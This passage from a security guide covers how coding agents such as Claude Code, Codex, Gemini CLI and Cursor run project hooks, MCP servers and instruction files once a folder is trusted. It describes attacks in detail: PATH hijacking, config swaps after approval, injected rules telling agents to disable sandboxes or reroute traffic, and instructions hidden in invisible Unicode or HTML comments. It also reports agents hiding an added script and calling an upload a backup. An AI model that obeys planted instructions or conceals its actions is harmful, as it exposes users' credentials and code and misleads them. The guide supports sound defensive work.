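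Claude Code also saves the answer for each folder, so the prompt does not return in later sessions, even if the project's files have changed. The exception is the user's home folder, where trust lasts only until the session ends.

### TrustFall and the four dialogs

*TrustFall* (Utevsky, May 2026) reported that one keypress could start a project's MCP server in four command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and Copilot CLI. Utevsky works for Adversa AI, which sells security for AI systems. For Claude Code, the test project needed only two small files. One defined a local server that opened the calculator, and the other approved that server on the user's behalf. Utevsky prepared equivalent files for the other agents.

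In all four, the server started as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. It ran outside any sandbox with the user's full permissions, so a hostile server could have read SSH keys, cloud credentials, shell history and the source code of other projects. It could also have kept a connection open to an attacker's computer.

A reviewer looking for script files could miss an MCP server, because its whole program can fit inside `.mcp.json`. The `command` and `args` fields show what will run. The server's name doesn't reliably indicate what it does, since anyone can call a server "linter" or "formatter".

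The four agents asked for trust in different ways. This is how Utevsky found their dialogs in May 2026:

| Agent | Mentions MCP servers | Lists the servers | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Yes |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

The vendors may have reworded these dialogs since then, and anyone who has moved from Gemini CLI to its successor should check what the new product shows.

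Claude Code's trust dialog became less informative. Before version 2.1, it warned that `.mcp.json` could execute code and offered three choices: trust everything, trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled, or refuse. In version 2.1.129, which Utevsky tested, the dialog displayed the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and stated that Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It no longer included the specific warning about `.mcp.json` or the option to trust the folder with its MCP servers disabled.

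Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* and SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* covered TrustFall but relied on Adversa's tests and statements. Datadog, a different company, provides better support. It found in August 2026 that Codex also started a project's server once the user trusted the folder.

Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 suggests that the TrustFall route still works in Claude Code. In interactive sessions, Claude Code asks the user before it uses a server from `.mcp.json`. Anthropic states that a project cannot approve its own servers until the user trusts the folder, after which Claude Code reads approvals from the project's settings. A user who trusts the folder can therefore still end up with the project's servers approved without being asked about them.

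On build servers, where nobody is present to answer, the same attack needs no keypress at all.

### Settings that a project may and may not change

Claude Code already ignores some settings when they come from a project. Utevsky compared these with the settings it accepts and found that some of the more powerful settings had less protection.

In May 2026, Claude Code did not let a project set `autoMode`, which adjusts the rules for the model that reviews actions, or `skipDangerousModePermissionPrompt`, which hides a warning about `bypassPermissions`. A project could request `bypassPermissions` itself, but Claude Code then showed a separate warning in red, with "No, exit" as the default answer. `permissions.allow` and the settings that approve a project's MCP servers took effect after the ordinary trust prompt, without any such warning.

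Utevsky's most telling comparison is between `bypassPermissions` and the server approvals. Claude Code gave the stronger warning for `bypassPermissions`, which lets the model run commands without asking. The model still has to decide to run each command, though, and may refuse a harmful one. A local server's program runs at startup, and the model has no chance to refuse it.

The gap has since widened in one respect, because a project can no longer turn on `bypassPermissions` at all. According to the current *Settings reference*, a project also can't remap the user's keystrokes in the prompt's Vim mode or relabel the model menu, but it can define hooks that run shell commands.

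According to Utevsky, Anthropic said the settings differ because they operate on different surfaces. It described the extra protection for `bypassPermissions` as an additional layer of defence on one surface, and did not accept that a boundary was missing on the other. This is a fair account of how the settings work, but it does not explain why the less direct route has the additional layer. A likelier reason is that teams want to share hooks and servers, while hardly anyone needs to share keyboard shortcuts, so the restrictions may reflect how useful a setting is to share as much as how dangerous it is.

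Utevsky proposed that Claude Code accept server approvals and "allow" rules only from outside the project, such as from the user's own folder, managed policy or command-line options. A team could still share its servers, but each member would have to opt in once. The change would stop the attack Utevsky tested, but a project could still start programs through hooks and environment variables.

The proposal also covers `.claude/settings.local.json`, because a project can supply that file too. If the file came with an ordinary clone, Git tracks it, so Anthropic holds back the file's allow rules until the user trusts the folder. An archive can contain an untracked copy, so reviewers should read the file and not assume that the user wrote it.

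### A second approval that covers only hooks

Datadog Security Labs traced how OpenAI added a separate approval for hooks to Codex in several steps. Version 0.122.0 stopped Codex from loading hooks and command rules from untrusted projects. From version 0.129.0, Codex also computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of each command hook's exact definition and skipped the hook until the user had reviewed that definition. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. Hooks from an organisation's managed configuration are exempt.

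With this review, the user in Check Point's test would have seen the hook's command before it ran. But Codex's review covers only the hook's definition, not the contents of any script the hook runs, so the user has to open the script as well.

The local MCP server in Datadog's Codex test did not go through this review. After the user trusted the folder, Codex started the server without a separate approval, a message from the model or a request to run a shell command.

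Codex therefore prompts the user a second time about one kind of startup command but not about another that can do much the same things, so an attacker can use the latter to avoid the second prompt.

The hook review is still useful because it shows the user a specific command when refusing it would cause little disruption. If it had also covered MCP servers, it would have blocked Datadog's test unless the user had approved the server. But a user who has carefully checked the hooks may wrongly conclude that nothing else in the project can run.

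### When the project chooses which Git runs

In Datadog's test of Claude Code, the researchers used the project's `.claude/settings.json` to put a folder from their repository at the front of `PATH`, an environment variable that lists the folders where the system looks for programs, in order. This made the agent run a `git` program from the project. The test used no hook or server.

The planted program recorded that it had run, then passed the request on to the real Git. Claude Code received the expected output, and the session continued as usual. A hostile program could have done the same, and the user would have seen no error.

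A rule that forbids projects from setting `PATH` would also need to cover three other variables that Datadog Security Labs named. `BASH_ENV` can make the Bash shell read a file when it starts, `NODE_OPTIONS` changes how Node.js starts, and `PYTHONPATH` changes where Python looks for code. Each takes effect only when the matching program runs, which may be long after the user answered the prompt.

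No list of forbidden variables can be complete, because each program, not the operating system, decides what a variable means. Any developer can write a tool that reads a variable and runs whatever it names, and the vendor of a coding agent cannot know which tools its users have installed or will install. Removing dangerous Git options one by one has the same weakness, but each version of Git at least has a fixed set of options.

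Vendors could let projects set only environment variables known to be harmless, instead of blocking a list of dangerous ones, but this would break some legitimate setups. They could also run the agent's own startup commands with the environment that the user had before opening the project. This would protect the harness's calls to Git but not the commands that the model runs later.

Anthropic has dealt with part of the problem on Windows. It announced on 9 November 2026 that Claude Code for Windows ignores relative and network locations in `PATH` when looking for programs it starts itself, such as Git. A relative location, which Datadog used in its test, starts from the current folder. The restriction helps because a stranger can write a relative location without knowing where the victim keeps the project. The announcement covers only Windows, so it is safer to assume that the finding still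 applies to macOS and Linux.

In the same changelog, Anthropic changed the `/ultrareview` command on 30 October 2026 to check trust before running Git, and noted that `claude ultrareview` already did so. The GitSpawn flaw in `claude ultrareview` was still open when Manifold published its findings on 1 September, but now appears to be fixed. Users should install a release from 30 October or later. However, Datadog's test shows that a trust check does not protect someone who has already trusted the folder.

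### Whether a "yes" is informed consent

Adversa reported TrustFall to Anthropic, which declined to treat it as a vulnerability. Anthropic regards the trust dialog as the security boundary for everything in the project's configuration. It fixes flaws that let a command run before the user answers the dialog, but it considers the user to have consented to commands that run afterwards.

Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there but argues that the dialog does not tell users what they are agreeing to. In Utevsky's view, a reasonable person takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it, and does not expect a program to start immediately and read files elsewhere on the computer.

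Anthropic's position is clear, and the company has applied it consistently to the flaws that Check Point and others found before the prompt. A developer who trusts a project will usually install its dependencies and run its tests anyway, and either step can run the project's code with the same rights. So extra questions about hooks or servers might add work without removing much risk. Datadog's result in Codex partly supports this, since a careful question about hooks still left another route open.

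Anthropic's own decisions count against the stronger claim that a "yes" is consent to everything. Claude Code refuses certain project settings even in a trusted folder, and it withholds credential variables from a project's `headersHelper` command. Those precautions would make little sense if trust meant full consent. In 2025, Anthropic also accepted that unclear wording could be a security flaw in itself. It published an advisory and rewrote the dialog, but version 2.1 then dropped the specific warning about MCP servers.

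Adversa's argument has weak points too. The newer dialog does state that Claude Code can execute files, and it drops the misleading phrase about permission that Check Point criticised. An experienced developer should also know that a program started from a folder is not confined to it. But the word "here" is still misleading, because it describes where the files are and not what they can access when they run.

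It is also uncertain how much a better dialog would help. Gemini CLI lists each server by name, but a reassuring name doesn't show which command will run. *SecurityWeek* compares Claude Code's prompt to browser warnings that nearly everyone clicks through, which is plausible but is not a measurement. Adversa, Check Point and Datadog did not test whether different wording changes people's decisions.

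Microsoft struggled with a similar problem in Visual Studio Code. *Workspace Trust* (2021) explains that the editor's developers first tried a discreet notification and put off asking about trust for as long as possible. They ended up with a large dialog that interrupts the user, and they acknowledged complaints that it kept appearing for each new folder. People who see a prompt this often can easily start answering it out of habit.

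A safe way to refuse may matter more than the wording of the trust prompt. In Visual Studio Code, users who are unsure can still read the project in restricted mode. Gemini CLI also restricts untrusted folders. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, Gemini CLI does not connect to MCP servers or load custom commands in these folders, and it asks before every tool use. Claude Code used to offer part of this protection by letting users trust a folder but disable the MCP servers.

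Adversa has the better case on the narrower question of what information the dialog gives users. The earlier version of Claude Code's dialog named the danger and offered a middle option in a few lines, so a vendor can do both briefly. Making "no" the default would also take little effort and would prevent users from consenting by accidentally pressing Enter. But Anthropic is right that no wording makes it safe to trust a hostile project, so users need a way to decide that doesn't depend on the dialog.

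### A rule for the decision

Datadog Security Labs recommends treating the decision to trust a project like the decision to run its setup script. A user should trust a folder only if they would let a program they hadn't read, from the same sender, run on their computer with all its current files and credentials.

The rule applies to each copy of a project separately, whatever the project's reputation. A developer who has installed a well-known library many times may reasonably trust its released version. A stranger's proposed change to that library needs a separate decision, because it may add a hook or a server. So does a fork, which is someone else's copy of the project and may differ from the original in a single settings file.

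Having created a project does not make it safe to trust either, although Claude Code's dialog asks about this. Datadog mentions three malicious npm packages that installed session-start hooks for Claude Code. The hooks ran whenever someone reopened an affected project. The project's owner could truthfully answer that they had created it and still start the attacker's command.

Whether to trust a folder depends as much on the computer as on the project. A laptop with production keys, a signed-in browser and an employer's source code is a poor place to try an unfamiliar project, but the same project may be acceptable on a disposable virtual machine that holds nothing of value. Anthropic recommends using virtual machines to run scripts and tools when working with untrusted content.

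Reading a folder's configuration before trusting it is worthwhile. An unexplained command, a changed `PATH` or a server configured to skip user approval is a good reason to refuse. Finding nothing suspicious is a much weaker reason to accept, because the attack may be in the one place the reviewer didn't check.

This leads to four practical answers:

- **Your own project, or one whose changes your team reviews:** Say yes if the copy came from the usual place and contains no unreviewed changes to the agent's configuration.
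- **A public project that you already run on this computer:** Say yes to the version that you would install anyway. Treat forks and unmerged changes as coming from a stranger.
- **A project from someone you don't know:** Say no on your everyday computer. Read it on the hosting site, or open it on a disposable machine without credentials.
- **A project that you can't place:** Say no for now. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* documentation gives the same advice for Visual Studio Code, where a user can always grant trust later.

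When a trust prompt appears, it is worth moving the selection to "no" before reading it. If you accepted a hostile project earlier, changing the answer won't undo what its programs have already done, so the computer needs the same checks as it would after running any other malicious program.

### Fake job interviews

Attackers don't have to hide a project's commands well if they can give the victim a strong reason to trust the folder. The fake recruiters of the Contagious Interview campaign used a job interview as that reason. Their attack used an editor task, but a coding agent's hooks and servers can also run commands once the victim trusts the folder.

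The job applicant from the earlier example would find it hard to judge the `parcel-tracker` exercise by its contents. A test command, a sample database and a hook that prints the time limit all have an obvious purpose in a programming test. If the recruiter had replaced the database server with something harmful, the files could have looked almost the same. The applicant wants to make a good impression and may have a deadline, so stopping to question the setup can feel risky.

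The trust prompt is badly suited to this situation because the applicant must decide whether to trust the project with little to go on except the recruiter, who may have seemed friendly and professional for weeks. The setup-script rule makes the decision easier. The applicant would be running a stranger's program, so the exercise does not belong on a computer with personal or work credentials.

A genuine employer should have no difficulty with an applicant who takes a few precautions:

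1. **Check that the job exists.** Contact the company through an address on its own website, not one that the recruiter supplied.
2. **Use a disposable machine.** Do not copy SSH keys, cloud credentials, password stores or other projects onto it, and do not sign in to personal accounts there.
3. **Give the agent its own key.** The agent needs a credential to reach its model, and a hostile project may try to steal it. Create a key with a low spending limit, in a workspace that contains no colleagues' files, and revoke it when the exercise is over.
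4. **Send back only the work.** Copy out the source files that you wrote and read them before opening them elsewhere. Leave the project's agent and editor configuration on the disposable machine.

A recruiter has no good reason to insist that an applicant use their everyday computer, switch off a security warning or trust the folder before reading it, so the applicant should end the exercise if this happens.

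The same approach works with other pretexts. Datadog Security Labs cites an open-source project that needs debugging and a sample application from a new vendor. In each case, the victim has agreed to help or to evaluate something before the trust prompt appears, so accepting the prompt seems like a small step in work already begun. It is better to choose which machine to use before downloading the project, while refusing is still easy.

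## Approving changes to a project already trusted

A developer usually answers the trust prompt for a shared project once, then pulls colleagues' commits into the same folder for months or years. Most coding agents save that answer for the folder, even if its contents later change. If a commit adds a hook or changes the command behind an MCP server, the agent treats the new command as already trusted.

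Security engineers call this a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw: a program checks something once and relies on the result later, when the thing may have changed. With a stolen GitHub token or a merged pull request, an attacker can reach every developer who has already approved the project, as soon as they pull the latest code and start their agent as usual. The attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone to open an unfamiliar project.

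### The reports to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reported this flaw in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The attack is much the same on each. The user trusts a folder with harmless configuration, a later commit changes the command of a local MCP server, and the agent runs the new command the next time it starts, without asking. Mindgard found nine more ways to exploit the flaw in Claude Code. Some ran commands, and others leaked data or allowed prompt injection. Gemini CLI's trust prompt shows the project's servers, but only when the user first opens the folder.

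*MCP Config Swap*, by the pseudonymous penetration tester Belt, explains why this happened in Claude Code. When a user approved a server, Claude Code added its name to a list in `.claude/settings.local.json`, and in later sessions it compared only the name. Belt approved a server called `helper` in version 2.1.63, pointed that name at a different script, and restarted Claude Code, which ran the script without a prompt. If a user had approved all of a project's servers at once, a commit could also add new ones.

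All three vendors closed Mindgard's reports without a fix. None disputed the behaviour, but they gave different reasons for accepting it:

- **Anthropic** replied that trusting a project includes trusting its future contents, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review. It told Belt that anyone who can change a project's `.mcp.json` already has significant trust within that project.
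- **OpenAI** also pointed out that the user had already trusted the repository. It added that asking again after changes could cause approval fatigue, especially if several developer tools asked about the same change.
- **Google** classed the behaviour as intended.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, since someone who can change `.mcp.json` can often change a test script too, and a prompt for MCP servers would not stop an attack through the script. But many teams run tests in a container or on a build server, while the agent starts MCP servers on a laptop that holds SSH keys and cloud credentials. A developer may also pull a change only to read it, and start the agent without running any tests.

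Code review is a weaker safeguard than Anthropic's reply implies. Mindgard gives the example of a pull request that touches forty files and changes a single word in `.mcp.json`. A reviewer who doesn't know that the `command` field starts a program has little reason to question that change. The trust prompt also contains no warning that a user's approval will cover people who join the project later.

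### Products that ask again

Cursor had the same flaw in 2025 but treated it as a vulnerability. Check Point Research found that Cursor tied its approval of an MCP server to the server's name, so the command and arguments could change without the user being asked again. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected and 1.3 as fixed. Cursor released the fix on 29 July 2025, according to heise online's *MCPoison*, and Mindgard counts 13 days from report to release. BeyondMachines reports that Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to a server's configuration, even one added space.

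Visual Studio Code also used to prompt users for approval again after a change. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* said that users had to confirm their trust in a server after adding it to a project or changing its configuration. The editor skipped this prompt if the user started the server directly from the configuration file. Mindgard cited the rule as evidence that asking users again was practical.

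Microsoft has since dropped the rule for servers that a project defines. As of December 2026, these servers inherit the folder's trust and can start without a separate prompt, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*. Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* confirms that only servers from other sources still require a separate trust decision. Microsoft now advises users to review the configuration themselves, including changes made by others. Developers who remember the old rule may still be relying on the prompt.

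Codex now offers some of the protection Mindgard asked for. It prompts for another review when a hook's definition changes, and it ignores some of the project settings Mindgard considered dangerous. MCP servers still had no such review in version 0.143.0, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*.

| Product | What the saved approval covers | New prompt if a project server's command changes | Source |
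|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The folder, and each server by name | No | Mindgard, Belt |
| Codex | The folder, and each hook by its definition | No | Mindgard, Datadog Security Labs |
| Gemini CLI | The folder | No | Mindgard |
| Cursor | Each server by its configuration | Yes, since version 1.3 | BeyondMachines |
| Visual Studio Code | The folder and its subfolders | No, although it did in June 2026 | Microsoft |

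The tests of Claude Code and Gemini CLI date from early 2026, and later versions may behave differently. Users can check their own version by approving a harmless server in an empty project, changing its command to another harmless program, and restarting the agent. If the new program runs without a new approval prompt, the old approval still covers it.

### How an agent could detect changes

Mindgard proposes tying trust to the contents of the files and not only to the folder. The harness would do this with hashes:

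1. When the user approves a project, the harness hashes the configuration files that can run commands, and every file they refer to, such as a hook's script.
2. It stores the hashes with the approval.
3. At the start of each session, it hashes the files again. If a hash differs, or someone has added or deleted a file, it pauses and shows the user what changed and who committed the change.
4. If the user approves, the harness stores the new hashes. If the user refuses, it does not run the changed configuration.

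Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration, according to Mindgard, so OpenAI would mainly need to make Codex prompt the user for approval again when the fingerprint changes.

The harness has to store the hashes outside the project's control. Belt suggests putting a hash beside each server's name in Claude Code's list of approvals. But once a user trusts a folder, Claude Code also accepts approvals from the project's own settings, so one commit could contain both a new command and a matching hash. Storing the hashes in the user's own folder, and ignoring any from the project, would prevent this.

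Claude Code reloads most settings while it runs, so checking only at the start of a session would miss a changed hook that a developer pulls later. The harness should compare hashes each time it reloads a file or starts a program named in that file. The committer's name is useful context but weak evidence of who made the change, because anyone can put any name on a Git commit.

### A hook whose script changes

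Suppose a team works on the `parcel-tracker` project and has a session-start hook with this command:

```
sh scripts/time-limit.sh
```

When the developers approve the hook, the script contains one line:

```
echo "Time limit: two hours"
```

On Tuesday, a colleague adds a line to `time-limit.sh` that runs a new script, `notice.sh`, to print the team's news. On Wednesday, someone edits `notice.sh` and nothing else. On Thursday, someone changes the hook's command so that it runs `start.sh` instead. Each commit changes what runs on every developer's computer at the start of a session, but the common ways of recording an approval detect different changes:

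| What the harness compares | Tuesday: `time-limit.sh` changes | Wednesday: `notice.sh` changes | Thursday: the command changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The folder's path | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The hook's definition | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| The definition and the script it names | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| The definition and every script it leads to | Detected | Detected | Detected |

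Codex compares the hook's definition, so it would ask again only on Thursday.

Mindgard's proposal corresponds to the last row, which is hard to implement fully. A script can work out another file's name while it runs, or download a program, and the harness can't reliably predict either from the script's text. Teams can make this easier by keeping each hook in one short script that calls no other project files.

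An external program can also change while every project file stays the same. Microsoft's example configuration for a Playwright server, which controls a web browser, specifies the package's `latest` version. If the publisher releases a new version, the computer may run different code even though the configuration and its hash have not changed. Hashing therefore works best with packages pinned to a specific version.

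### The objection about approval fatigue

OpenAI's concern is reasonable, but Mindgard replies that MCP and hook definitions rarely change, so most users would see no prompts in an ordinary week. This is only an estimate. It is plausible for MCP and hook definitions but much less so for instruction files and general scripts, which can change every day in an active project.

A harness can avoid many pointless prompts. It can compare the meaning of a definition instead of its exact text, so that an extra space between two fields doesn't count as a change. It can also remember every version the user has approved, so that switching between Git branches doesn't trigger the same prompt again. OpenAI's point about overlapping tools is harder to address, because separate products would have to share their approvals.

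The harness doesn't have to interrupt the user. Microsoft now opens new folders in restricted mode by default and shows a banner instead of the earlier dialog. The harness could likewise leave a changed hook or server off and display a short notice. People who needed it would review the change, and everyone else could safely ignore the notice.

A tool can therefore limit approval fatigue by not asking about every changed file, but it should still ask before running startup commands that have changed. Cursor has asked about changed servers since 2025, and direnv, which loads environment variables when a developer enters a folder, has long required a new approval whenever its configuration file changes.

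### When the agent edits its own configuration

A coding agent can edit files, which may include its own configuration. An attacker who uses prompt injection to make the model change a setting doesn't need a commit or any access to the repository. The hostile text can be in a web page, an issue or a message that the model reads during ordinary work.

CVE-2025-53773 affected GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code. Injected text could lead the agent to change the project's editor settings so that the agent could run commands without approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025. CVE-2025-54135 affected Cursor, which required approval for the agent to edit an existing MCP configuration file but not to create one. Injected text could therefore lead the agent to create a file that defined a new server, which Cursor would then run. Tenable lists version 1.3.9 as the fix.

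Comparing hashes would help here too, since a changed file has a new hash whether a colleague or the model edited it. But the agent must not be able to change the stored hashes or approve its own edits.

Some tools now ask for approval before making some of these edits. Visual Studio Code can ask before the agent edits sensitive files, but Microsoft warns that the check doesn't cover every change made by commands and other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass it. Claude Code's file tools ask before editing settings files, and on 30 October 2026 Anthropic extended this to the local copy of an organisation's managed settings. The same day, it added `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which in every permission mode stops the file tools from writing outside the working folders. This helps protect configuration in the user's home folder, but a shell command may still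 be able to change it.

The model in Claude Code can write mods, which are extensions to Claude Code itself. Since 9 November 2026, Claude Code no longer asks before turning on these mods in auto mode, the default for interactive sessions. A mod's tool calls also run without a permission prompt, even if the user's rules would normally require one, but deny rules and organisation policy still apply. Users who want to decide about each new mod can use manual mode.

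### Reviewing configuration changes as a team

Teams can require a knowledgeable person to review these files without waiting for vendors to add new prompts. On GitHub, a file called `CODEOWNERS` assigns parts of a repository to particular reviewers. This example covers the main agent configuration and the folder where the team keeps its hook scripts:

```
.claude/             @parcel-team/agent-reviewers
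.codex/              @parcel-team/agent-reviewers
.agents/             @parcel-team/agent-reviewers
.cursor/             @parcel-team/agent-reviewers
.gemini/             @parcel-team/agent-reviewers
.vscode/             @parcel-team/agent-reviewers
.github/             @parcel-team/agent-reviewers
.mcp.json            @parcel-team/agent-reviewers
AGENTS.md            @parcel-team/agent-reviewers
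AGENTS.override.md   @parcel-team/agent-reviewers
CLAUDE.md            @parcel-team/agent-reviewers
GEMINI.md            @parcel-team/agent-reviewers
/scripts/hooks/      @parcel-team/agent-reviewers
```

These lines belong at the end of the file because GitHub uses the last matching rule. Keeping `CODEOWNERS` in `.github` means the same reviewers must approve changes to it.

The file requests reviews but doesn't require them unless the team also changes the rules for its main branch. Those rules should require approval from code owners, prevent administrators from bypassing it, and cancel existing approvals when someone pushes another commit. Without the last rule, a contributor could get a harmless change approved and then add a hostile one before merging. The same gap between checking and using affects the agents.

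A changed command is much easier to see in a separate pull request for agent configuration than among forty files. The reviewer should read the full command and its arguments, any environment variables, and every script the command runs. The reviewer should also check for new server approvals and unpinned package versions.

Required review protects only the branches it covers, so developers need a routine for other changes. Before pulling, they can close the agent, run `git fetch`, and look at the incoming changes:

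```
git diff 'HEAD...@{u}' -- '*.claude/*' '*.mcp.json' '*.codex/*' \
  '*.agents/*' '*.cursor/*' '*.gemini/*' '*.vscode/*' '*.github/*' \
  '*AGENTS*.md' '*CLAUDE.md' '*GEMINI.md' 'scripts/hooks/*'
```

If an approved MCP server in Claude Code has changed and nobody can explain why, the developer can add its name to `disabledMcpjsonServers`, which blocks it in every permission mode. According to Anthropic, `claude mcp reset-project-choices` clears earlier approvals, so Claude Code prompts for approval of the project's servers again in interactive sessions.

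If maintainers check out a stranger's pull request in their usual folder, the agent may load its unmerged configuration under the trust they gave to the main project. It is safer to read the change on the hosting site first, then test it in a new clone on a disposable machine. A Git worktree, an extra working folder for the same repository, is not a good substitute for a new clone, because Claude Code has used the link between worktrees to decide whether a folder is already trusted. In Visual Studio Code, the new clone must also be outside any trusted parent folder, or it will inherit that folder's trust.

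## Reading instruction files and skills for hostile content

A reviewer can often tell what a hook or an MCP server will do by reading its command. Instruction files and skills are harder to judge because they contain ordinary prose, which a model interprets. An instruction such as "save a backup after each edit" may be part of a team's normal routine or a way to steal files.

Newer models resist crude attacks better than 2025 models did. Researchers still get hostile text past many of them, so a person should read these files before an agent does.

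### Why filters have nothing to separate

A command addressed to an AI model is out of place in an email or a web page. A user who asks an agent to summarise a supplier's email expects it to contain information, so a filter can look for text that reads like an order. Several defences rely on this expectation. Some developers train models to give text from tools and documents less authority than the user's request. Others mark outside text with special delimiters so that the model treats it only as data. A stricter design fixes the plan from the user's request before the model reads anything else.

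These defences work poorly on instruction files. AGENTS.md is written for the model to follow, and almost every line of a skill is an instruction. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter for skills would have to recognise bad instructions, not just detect instructions. Fixing the plan in advance doesn't work either, because a useful skill adds steps that the user never mentioned.

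Whether an instruction is harmful can also depend on the task. Sharing a summary with the team through a collaboration tool is normal when the agent has been editing internal documentation, but it leaks data if the agent has been working with credentials. A reviewer can't judge this from the file alone, because it depends on which destinations the organisation has approved and what the agent has read.

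Prompt Security, which sells protection for AI tools, notes that the AGENTS.md specification has no security model and does not separate documentation from privileged instructions. Developers may skim the file as they would a README, even though the agent treats it as policy.

### The Rules File Backdoor and invisible text

Karliner (2025) gave an early demonstration of the problem in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* and named it the Rules File Backdoor. Karliner works for Pillar Security, which sells security for AI systems. "Rules file" was Cursor's name for an instruction file.

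Pillar's researchers wrote a rules file that appeared to contain ordinary advice about HTML but also had instructions in characters that don't appear on screen. When they asked Cursor for a simple web page, the agent added a script from a site that an attacker could control. Its reply didn't mention the script, because the hidden text included an instruction not to mention it. The researchers demonstrated the same attack in GitHub Copilot.

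The attack put the harmful code into the developer's own product, so a sandbox around the agent would not have prevented it. The rules file would also have affected every colleague who used it and anyone who forked the project.

Unicode includes many invisible characters. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes the Tags block, which contains an invisible counterpart of each printable ASCII character. Almost no font displays these characters, but several leading models have read them as ordinary text and followed instructions written in them. One title in the reference list of Karliner's article includes instructions in tag characters for a model to print emoji and add a joke about getting hacked, but a person sees only the title.

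Zero-width characters can carry text too. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) describes encoding text in binary, with two of these characters as 0 and 1. A 12-character message becomes 96 invisible characters, so a file that looks short but is surprisingly large deserves a closer look.

An attacker can also hide text in a Markdown file using HTML comments, which need no unusual characters and don't appear in a formatted view. According to *When Skills Lie* (2026), the model receives the raw text of a skill, including comments the reviewer can't see. Anyone who reads a project on its hosting site should therefore read the raw file rather than the formatted page.

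Pillar reported the attack to both vendors. Cursor replied that the risk was the user's responsibility and kept that position after Pillar sent more details. GitHub answered that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions, but on 1 May 2025 it added a warning on github.com for files that contain hidden Unicode text. This was an improvement because Pillar had found that the characters were invisible even during pull request review. The warning doesn't cover HTML comments, which are ordinary characters, and it doesn't appear when someone reads the file in a terminal.

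Visual Studio Code can also highlight invisible characters, but it has shipped with the highlighting turned off for Markdown, the format of AGENTS.md and SKILL.md. Reviewers who rely on the editor should check that `editor.unicodeHighlight.invisibleCharacters` is on for Markdown files.

### The AGENTS.md file in a downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack on one of the company's customers. Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, and its software had stopped a coding agent from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the customer's downloads folder, where the agent's session had started. The file looked like routine engineering guidelines but had hostile instructions near the end.

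Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever suggests that a web page saved it, since a page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems require approval before a downloaded program can run, but a text file isn't a program, so this check doesn't apply to it. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever reproduced this route only in a demonstration. BleepingComputer, a security news site, tried the demonstration page in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox displayed a notification but saved the file without asking, while Brave asked first.

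Forever then tested the customer's file in Codex. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts, whatever task the user gave it. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The file's length (13 KB) and dull tone seem to have helped the attack, because Codex refused a short request to install the package.

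Two of the file's instructions would have looked suspicious to an attentive reader, because there is no good reason to include either in a project's coding guidelines. One was to add a local server to `~/.codex/config.toml`, the user's own configuration, so that later Codex sessions in any folder would start it. The other was to start a second Codex session with approvals and the sandbox switched off.

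Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers used a CLAUDE.md to ask the model to save a setting that would send its requests through what they described as a company's internal gateway. The gateway was a server the researchers controlled, so it received Claude Code's requests and the user's login token. This worked about half the time. Check Point had redirected the same traffic by putting the change in a project's settings file, but here the model made the change itself.

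Both success rates come from Forever alone. The company also reports that about half of its customers run an agent in the downloads folder. This is plausible because people ask agents to sort that folder, but Forever's customers may not be typical.

Markovic reports that Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, and that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. OpenAI's documentation doesn't confirm this, so it is safer not to assume that refusing to trust a folder keeps the file from the model. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that Claude Code, which used to ignore AGENTS.md, has read it since September 2026 in projects without a CLAUDE.md. The take-home exercise from the earlier example has no CLAUDE.md, so its AGENTS.md would now reach the model in Claude Code as well as Codex.

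Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents followed their instruction files as designed. The loading did work as designed, but a vendor could still make its agent skip instruction files in a downloads folder, or ask the user before loading them, since sorting files there doesn't require project instructions. Until vendors do this, users should start agents in a folder that contains only the files for the task, and never in Downloads.

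### Experiments with hostile skills

In October 2025, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko showed in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* that an attacker could make a skill hostile with a small change. They took Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint files and added an instruction to run a backup script after each edit. The script uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

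The researchers asked Claude Code to change a slide and, when prompted to approve Python commands for the edit, chose "Yes, and don't ask again". That approval usually covered the backup script, which also ran as a Python command, so the upload needed no further consent. Claude Code's closing summary mentioned only a backup. The experiment was small, but it shows why a reviewer needs to read a script rather than trust its name.

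*Skill-Inject*, published in February 2026, turned the idea into a benchmark. It pairs hostile instructions with ordinary tasks, giving 202 combinations across 23 skills. Schmotz and colleagues ran them in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The table gives the results for the plainly harmful instructions, such as those to delete the whole file system or encrypt the user's files for ransom. The second column shows how often the model carried out the instruction in a single run. The third shows how often at least one attempt succeeded when the researchers tried each instruction at five different points in the skill.

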